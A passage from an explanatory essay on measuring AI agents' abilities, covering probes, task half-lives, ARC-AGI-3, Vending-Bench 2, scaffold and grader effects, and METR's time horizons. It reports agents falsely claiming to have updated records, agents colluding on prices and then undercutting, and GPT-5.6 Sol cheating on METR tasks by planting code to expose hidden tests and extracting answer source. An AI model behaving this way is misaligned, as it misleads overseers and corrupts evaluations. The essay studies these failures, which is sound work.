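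To separate the two, the researchers trained probes, small programs meant to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. Given the activity just before the model began to reason, the best probe identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but was poor at locating walls. A simpler probe identified only about 39% of the squares on one grid size, so the information wasn't stored in an easily readable form.

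The researchers then checked the model's moves against the map that the probe had recovered. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. This suggests that many of the errors came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than poor planning, a distinction that whole-task results can't provide.

We have reasons to be cautious about that figure. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to its goal, so a wrong move could fit an inaccurate map by luck. In the most maze-like grids, where luck helps less, the share was 37%. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than they fitted the recovered map, which we wouldn't expect if the map accurately recorded the model's beliefs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has a blurred idea of where things are, and that reducing that idea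 to one position for the agent and one for the goal loses information. Allowing several likely positions improved the fit, but it also gave every move more chances to count as right.

A second kind of probe was meant to read the model's planned moves. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe correctly predicted the next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It correctly predicted the next five moves in only a few per cent of cases, which is still far better than guessing.

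Being able to read information in a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. The researchers tested whether it does by replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. They conclude that the causal link has yet to be established.

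Probes therefore let researchers partly observe one hidden component, the model's picture of its surroundings, in a small artificial world. They could train the probe because they had full access to the model and knew the correct contents of every square. An evaluator who wants to know why an agent mismanaged a business project has no comparable set of correct answers, and often no access to the inside of the model. A probe also detects only what its designer thought to look for, so it won't reveal a skill that is missing from the list.

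### What would show that separate tests are enough

Separate skill tests would be sufficient if they could predict success on whole tasks that nobody had used to make the predictions. An experiment could test this with several current models and a few hundred tasks from many fields:

1. List the skills that each task needs and the rule for combining them before running any model.
2. Test each skill alone, often enough to get a precise success rate.
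3. Test each skill again inside the whole task, supplying correct results for the other parts. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) does this by giving web agents an accurate plan, so that their remaining failures come from carrying it out.
4. Predict the results of new tasks that use the skills in different proportions, and then run those tasks with the same tools and budget.

For comparison, another method would predict the new results from the models' results on other whole tasks. If the separate tests predicted about as well as this method, and skills had nearly the same success rates in steps 2 and 3, evaluators could rely on separate tests. This would also support the combining rule, since a wrong rule would fail when the proportions changed.

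For any given model, the predictions might instead be too high by a similar proportion on every task. The stable order of the models in the block experiments makes this plausible. Evaluators could then keep the separate tests and add one measurement of how well each model uses its skills in larger tasks. But if the errors depended on which skills a task combined, as they did with the soft prompts, evaluators would need to test those combinations directly.

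## Testing systems that act instead of answering

When a system acts, its early choices partly determine what it faces later, an effect called path dependence. *AutoVend* (2026), a test in which agents run vending machines, points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them. An agent that spends most of its money on umbrellas just before a dry spell will start the next month with little cash and many unsold umbrellas. A more careful agent taking the same test will have an easier month.

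One error can also lead to others. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes how a false statement can lead an agent to call the wrong tool, and how a mistake stored in its memory can distort later decisions. Some agents in that study reported that they had updated a record when they had not called the tool that updates it. Their final messages looked fine, and the failure was visible only in the log of their actions.

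Two systems that score almost the same on a test of single steps can perform very differently on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. A system that gets 99% of steps right completes the task $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the time. One that gets 99.9% right completes it about 90% of the time.

The weaker system could match the stronger one without making fewer mistakes. If it found and fixed nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.1% of its steps would leave an uncorrected error, and it too would complete the task 90% of the time. A test that scores only first answers would not detect this improvement.

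### Ord's constant-hazard model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord applied this reasoning to data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR had given agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, measured each task's length by how long a human takes, and estimated the length at which each agent would succeed half the time.

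Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task and $T_{50}$ is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 25% of two-hour tasks. The longest task at which it succeeds with probability $p$ is

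$$T_p=T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The longest task an agent can complete with 80% success is about a third of its half-life. For 90% success it is a seventh, and for 99% it is a seventieth. An agent with a one-hour half-life can therefore reach 99% success only on tasks of up to 52 seconds.

Ord's model has one adjustable number and METR's curve has two, but the model fitted METR's data about as well. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take them 15 minutes. From the 59-minute estimate, Ord's model predicts 19 minutes for the 80% level, which is within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

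People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would leave them with 0.4% success at 12 hours. (Ord's article gives 6.25%, but that doesn't follow from halving every 1.5 hours.) Their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%. This could mean that people are better at correcting themselves, but Ord noted that pooling people of different ability would also make the curve fall more slowly.

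In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had added a second number, $k$, which lets the failure rate change with task length:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

If $k=1$, the rate is constant, and if $k$ is below 1, it declines. Every AI model had a $k$ significantly below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had about 0.37. For three agents that all succeed at half of one-hour tasks, these values imply quite different results at other lengths:

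| Length of task | $k=1$ (constant) | $k=0.6$ (typical AI) | $k=0.37$ (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a declining failure rate even if the agent never recovers from errors. Suppose such an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and four hours on the rest. It would complete about 28% of four-hour tasks and 13% of eight-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, it would complete only 28% squared, or 8%, of the eight-hour tasks. METR's data come from different tasks of different lengths, so they can't show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as one task proceeds.

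The data also leave task lengths at high reliability very uncertain. The curve with $k$ fits slightly worse than METR's and puts the 99% length at a twentieth of what METR's implies. That gap is large enough to determine whether an agent is useful for work that needs 99% reliability. Ord slightly prefers the shorter estimate because he finds that curve more plausible before taking the data into account.

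### Games with undisclosed rules

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out what to do in an unfamiliar place. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, describes the test's design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It has 135 small games, and the foundation keeps 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a square. No one explains the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. At launch, the instructions to AI models began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

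The designers wanted the games to test four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, identifying a goal, and planning and carrying out a route to it. Like the earlier ARC puzzles, the games need little general knowledge, and they use no words, numbers or cultural symbols. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. They also required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

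The score depends on how many actions the system takes. If a typical successful human needs $h$ actions for a level and the system needs $a$, the system scores $(h/a)^2$ on that level, with limited extra credit for beating the human. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%. Thinking and calculation don't count as actions. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.

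Suppose a system matches the human on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two, and never finishes the last. Its score is

$$\frac{1(1)+2(1)+3(0.25)+4(0.25)+5(0)}{15}\approx 32\%,$$

although it completed 80% of the levels.

In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% in its best configuration, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2 in November, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games. Astra recorded the rules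 in its own compact notation, which it used to track objects and plan its moves.

This is strong evidence that a general-purpose model can discover rules and goals that nobody has told it. It is weaker evidence of power to reach goals in every setting, as ARC Prize acknowledges. Each game has a fixed goal and is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Most games take a person only a few minutes, and wasted moves lower the score but seldom have long-term consequences.

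### A year of running a vending machine

Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, mainly tests how agents handle long-delayed consequences. The original version, *Vending-Bench* (2025), used very simple subtasks, such as ordering stock and setting prices, yet the agents often did worse as the simulation went on. This kind of failure is hard to detect in a test that ends after one order.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a vending machine to run for one year in a simulated San Francisco. The agent searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, orders goods, moves them from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, and even reliable ones can close. Deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the simulation ends early if the agent fails to pay this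 fee for more than ten days in a row. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. On 23 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The best agents used their tools at a steady rate all year and got low prices by bargaining or switching suppliers.

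Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000. Astra earned about a quarter of that, in the same month that it nearly completed ARC-AGI-3. The $63,000 figure doesn't come from a person taking the test, so it shouldn't carry much weight. Even so, Astra's two results suggest very different amounts of room for improvement.

The tests sample different parts of reaching a goal:

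| Part of reaching a goal | ARC-AGI-3 | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the goal is | Yes | No, the instructions state it |
| Discovering how the environment works | Yes, from nothing | Partly, from sales and suppliers |
| Using knowledge of the world | Very little | Yes |
| Negotiating | No | Yes, with simulated suppliers |
| Coping with late or uncertain events | No | Yes |
| Living with choices for a long time | Only within a short game | For a simulated year |

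Neither requires physical work, gaining the trust of real people, or choosing between goals that conflict. A dollar balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which several agents compete on the same street and can email one another. The models began to coordinate their prices, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it. An owner might well object to both the coordination and the undercutting, but neither would lower an agent's score unless it lost money.

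Other simulated businesses include a supermarket and a group of online shops that share a warehouse. They add variety, but they are all retail businesses, so success in them would be poor evidence that an agent could manage a laboratory.

### Results that depend on the scaffold and the budget

Changing the harness can affect the result of an interactive test more than changing the model does. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. With the foundation's standard harness, which let it keep only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. At low reasoning effort, it scored 98.0% with the first harness and 17.5% with the standard one.

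The foundation now reports both results because they measure different things. The standard harness puts models from all companies under the same conditions, while the other lets each model use the memory features its developer built for it. Neither contains a strategy for the games. A harness that does can produce very misleading scores. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed on a few public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness.

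Changing a model's scaffold, or harness, can also greatly affect its scores on tests of practical work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software-repair test, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. It also cites differences of up to nearly 48 percentage points on another software test. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a smaller difference for the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 52.1% against 57.8%, but one scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens as the other.

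A scaffold can change how models rank if it helps some more than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agreed across scaffolds. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a set of web tasks, though the second estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). *A²E* (2026) compared nine harnesses and likewise found that the best one depended on the task and the model.

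Chance accounts for some of these differences. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by up to 26.7 percentage points on τ-bench, a test of customer service. But the comparison used only 15 tasks, so the largest change amounts to four tasks, and the noise from running each task once was about two tasks.

Budgets are hard to equalise because agents can spend them in different ways. With the standard harness, Astra's run at maximum reasoning effort cost about $26,000, while the run with no reasoning cost almost $50,000 and scored lower, at 35.2%. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) deals with this by publishing the accuracy and cost of every combination of model and scaffold, so readers can see which does best at a given cost.

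### Checkers that accept wrong work

Scoring a multiple-choice test takes only a list of correct letters, but scoring an interactive test requires checking whether a database, program or web page ended up in the right state, which can go wrong in more ways. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for such tests that separates task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that a system can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the checker passes the work if and only if the task is complete.

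"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" applied its checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. In the airline part of τ-bench, some requests are impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the right response is to leave the database alone. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

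Other checkers had different faults. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overestimated correctness by 31 percentage points because it used too few kinds of input. Zhu and colleagues removed an overestimate of 33 points from CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, by revising it with the checklist.

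Checkers can also reject correct work. In OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, the checker's outdated instructions for finding items on web pages caused the test to underestimate performance by 28% in the Chrome section. The checklist recommends including an automatic solver that proves each task is possible, and investigating odd results, such as agents that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones. Running an agent that does nothing is another easy way to test the benchmark.

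### Disagreement between graders

When no fixed rule can judge the work, testers use people or language models as graders. Their agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of runs at random. They will agree 82% of the time without having looked at anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For these two graders, $\kappa=0$.

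*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and related grading methods and found that 26 reported no agreement figure corrected for chance. It also reports that agreement figures were missing, incomplete or unsuitable in about 80% of the papers, but this estimate is less certain because the share ranged from 61% to 84% across the four raters who classified them.

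Caban also cites Gurram's comparison of automatic graders with two human graders. The people agreed with each other at $\kappa=0.835$. A single language model reached 0.567 and a panel of three reached 0.432, so adding judges didn't help. A rule that searched the answer for certain words reached 0.049, little better than chance. Such a rule can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. For example, a rule that looks for "Paris" will accept an answer that denies Paris is the capital of France.

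Tests with simulated customers add another source of error. Caban describes work by Seshadri and colleagues in which replacing one simulated customer with another changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Agents did worse with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones.

Caban proposes that these problems multiply:

$$V_{\text{total}}\le V_1\times V_2\times V_3.$$

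$V_1$ is how well the tasks represent the ability, $V_2$ is how closely simulated users match real ones, and $V_3$ is how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. If a test loses 30%, 20% and 25% of its validity at the three stages, at most $0.7\times0.8\times0.75$, or 42%, remains. Caban estimates $V_1$ at 0.62 for τ-bench, 0.72 for OSWorld, 0.59 for SWE-bench and 0.97 for WebArena, a test of web tasks. For τ-bench, $V_2$ is 0.88 with speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 with speakers of African American Vernacular English. He gives no total for any of the four tests because nobody has a suitable value of $V_3$.

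The formula is a useful reminder to check every stage, but we can't use it to correct a score. Caban presents it as a heuristic, not a theorem. Its inputs also measure different things. The SWE-bench figure comes from the share of leaderboard positions that changed after researchers added better tests, not the share of faulty tasks. The τ-bench figure comes from its airline tasks, while the figures for simulated users come from its retail tasks. Faults can also offset one another, since one checker may pass bad work while another fails good work.

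### Whether single-answer tests give the same ranking

Single-answer tests often rank models in the same order as tests that require action, so a tester might reasonably prefer them given all these difficulties. ARC Prize lists 19 models with scores on both ARC-AGI-2, a set of single-answer puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3. It does not publish a correlation between the two, but the rank correlation calculated from its list is about 0.89. Similarly, in Zhu's 2026 analysis of twelve benchmarks, an average of the other eleven predicted most of the variation in each test of practical work.

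A high correlation over a wide range can hide large differences among similar models, however. Eight of the 19 models scored between 90% and 96% on ARC-AGI-2. Their scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 7.8% to 100%. Some examples:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |

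Of GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 5.5, the model that scored higher on the puzzles did far worse in the games. Part of the gap may come from the harness, which isn't listed for each score. ARC-AGI-2 is also close to saturation for these models.

In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) tested 35 model configurations on office tasks with files and databases. Rankings from traditional benchmarks were a poor guide to performance on these tasks, and newer versions of the Llama and Qwen models didn't always beat older ones. The result may not apply to the best current systems, because most of the models tested were open ones that are now old. Roig also works for a company that sells AI software to businesses.

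Even a low correlation wouldn't prove that acting is a separate ability, because noise lowers correlations. If two tests measure exactly the same thing, the highest expected correlation between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, that is 0.67. Researchers therefore have to run the interactive test several times and measure how consistent its scores are.

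The most informative comparison would use a dozen models that single-answer tests can't separate, with no model near the top of any scale. Researchers could run each model repeatedly in several unrelated environments, such as unfamiliar games, a simulated business and software repair, using the same scaffolds and budgets. If the same models did much better in every environment and with every scaffold, acting well would be a general ability that single-answer tests miss. If the ranking stayed the same on repeated runs but changed between environments, the abilities those tests miss would be specific to each kind of work. If the models hardly differed, single-answer tests would be enough to rank them.

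The same experiment could directly measure recovery from mistakes. Halfway through each run, the researchers would plant the same mistake, such as a wrong price in the agent's notes, and record how often each model found it and repaired the damage.

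## Task length as a measure of capability

ARC-AGI-3 counts a system's moves and Vending-Bench 2 counts its dollars, so neither score shows how large a job the system could take on elsewhere. METR, whose data Ord used for his half-life model, reports results in human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Most people can understand a two-hour job more easily than a score of 62.7% on a set of games.

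Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say that METR's chart of rising time horizons has encouraged calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure.

1. METR chooses tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.
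2. It pays experienced professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
3. It gives the model a scaffold and runs it on every task several times, typically six to eight. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
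4. It fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If $t$ is the length of a task, $h$ the agent's time horizon and $\beta$ the slope, the curve is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}.$$

METR's model is the Rasch model with a slope added, using the logarithm of the time horizon as ability and the logarithm of the time people take as difficulty. Since difficulty is based on human times, testing another AI model doesn't change it.

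Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and a slope of one per doubling. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is $1/(1+e^{2})$, or about 12%.

| Length of task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 88% |
| 1 hour | 73% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 27% |
| 8 hours | 12% |
| 16 hours | 5% |

The same curve gives the horizon at any other level of reliability. This agent's 80% horizon is about 46 minutes.

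To fit the curve, METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the agent's results most probable. Some tasks are close variants, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a task with no variants, instead of 16 times.

### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in an agent's two-hour horizon are the time a human would take to do the task. The figure doesn't mean the agent can work alone for two hours, and it may not need that long, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

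An agent that has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall may do much better on some of them than on others. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives such an agent the same kind of two-hour job every day may therefore see it succeed nearly always or hardly ever.

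METR times people who have little or no background on the task, like a new employee or a freelancer. A programmer who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a working day.

The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

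### From four minutes to more than 16 hours

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with a suite of 170 tasks and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, a scoring rule was wrong or a task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

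The new suite gave different estimates for the same models. The table shows some of these estimates in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | March 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

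After METR added new tasks, its estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of task length dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties from the old ones, which it calls a natural consequence of adding tasks without a rigid selection rule.

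The doubling time also depends on where the trend starts. On the enlarged suite it is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, while a trend going back to 2019 gives 196 days. An agent had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Ten more months of growth would have taken the leading horizon to about 35 hours at the slowest of these rates, 59 hours at the middle rate and 124 hours at the fastest. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* similarly presents four statistical models that fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

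The agent with the 12-hour horizon was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had predicted in January that the leading horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end horizon would pass 100 hours. She treated the 12-hour figure as a rough estimate, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably, which left few tasks that could distinguish a better model from it.

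METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite.

METR's figures put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. Its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and the fitted curve still gives it a 37% chance of success at 30 hours, which is longer than any task in the suite. The lower part of the curve is extrapolated, and a few results on long tasks can move the 50% point by many hours.

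As models improve, a task suite can measure them for longer if the required success rate is higher. According to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, Mythos was modestly above the trend at 80% success, where the suite still had enough tasks that models failed. At 95%, all models score low because they all struggle with some tasks, including quick ones. A model can therefore finish some jobs that would take a person days and still be unreliable at others that take minutes.

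### How the choice of curve changes the result

In March 2026, METR examined how much its results depended on its statistical methods and found that doing better on easy tasks could lower a model's time horizon. Changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes reduced its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Suppose it gives an agent a 99.9% chance on a group of easy tasks and the agent passes 90% of them. METR's fitting rule penalizes this error about 18 times as heavily as predicting 50% and observing 40%, although both predictions are off by about ten points. The fit avoids the penalty by making the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve tends to cross 80% earlier and 50% later, so a few failures on trivial tasks can raise the headline figure. In the altered data,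 which had no such failures, the curve was steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

For the same reason, the 80% horizon isn't an independent check on the 50% horizon. METR (2026) acknowledges that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at hard tasks, because the fit has only two adjustable numbers per model.

Until March 2026, METR's software also mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

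The analyst then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A simple method with a single slope for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and also found that a shared slope predicted better than METR's standard method. They improved the predictions further by allowing the relationship between human time and difficulty to curve. In their fit, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore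 much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Across the whole suite, human time was still a good guide to how hard a task is for AI.

The choice of tasks affects a model's measured time horizon more than the choice of curve fitted to the results. METR considers it the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of the tasks are public, and removing them cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from five machine-learning research tasks, known as RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 passed every run of one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at this kind of work. Adding or removing a few such tasks would have noticeably changed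 the model's measured horizon.

### Uncertain human times

The human times are imprecise. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates fall within a factor of four. On the same assumptions, the geometric mean of four attempts would fall within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time.

Even if errors in recorded task times are as likely to be high as low, the longest recorded times are too high on average. A task can rank among the longest because it really is long or because its recorded time is too high. A model that passes those tasks therefore gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. Treating every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent horizons by 10–15%.

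METR also tried a method called SIMEX, in which the analyst adds more noise to the human times, measures how much the horizons grow, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizons without noise. This reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The adjustment is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

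Another fault has the opposite effect and makes horizons too short. METR averages only successful attempts, so if one person finishes a task in three hours and three others give up after a whole day, it counts as a three-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in late November, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. If this correction and METR's noise adjustment could simply be multiplied, a 40% rise and a 30% cut would almost cancel out.

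ErnestScribbler also allowed for METR's testers being systematically faster or slower than typical experts. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, which moves the chart up or down without changing its slope. With a doubling time of 131 days, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. That shift matters little for predicting whether something will happen this decade, but a company deciding what to delegate this week needs an accurate figure for the horizon itself.

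An error that grows with task length would be more damaging. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks, and true growth has been faster than the chart shows.

### When a model cheats

All these calculations assume that METR can tell whether a run succeeded. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model run on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model put hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

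The result depended on how METR counted such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, an increase that would take about 20 months at the rate of growth since 2023. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task six times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if METR counts the cheating as failure, 67% if it leaves those runs out and 83% if it counts them as successes. When a suite has few long tasks, a handful of such cases can determine the horizon.

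METR wants to know how the model would have done if it had worked honestly, and none of the rules measures that. Counting the tasks it cheated on as failures can make it seem weaker than it is, because it might have been able to solve some of them without cheating. Leaving those tasks out discards all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Cheating is arguably a form of capability. Finding hidden code takes skill, and that skill matters to anyone worried about what an AI system might do if it ignored its instructions. But the model also succeeded because METR left the code where it could be found. A company that asks for a new program has no finished copy hidden on its computer, so these successes are weak evidence of whether the model could write one.

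METR considers none of the figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Cheating rates may therefore vary between test set-ups even when the model's skill at the work doesn't.

### The November 2026 update

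On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newest evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They focused on abilities that could speed up AI research and development, and concluded that these abilities are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

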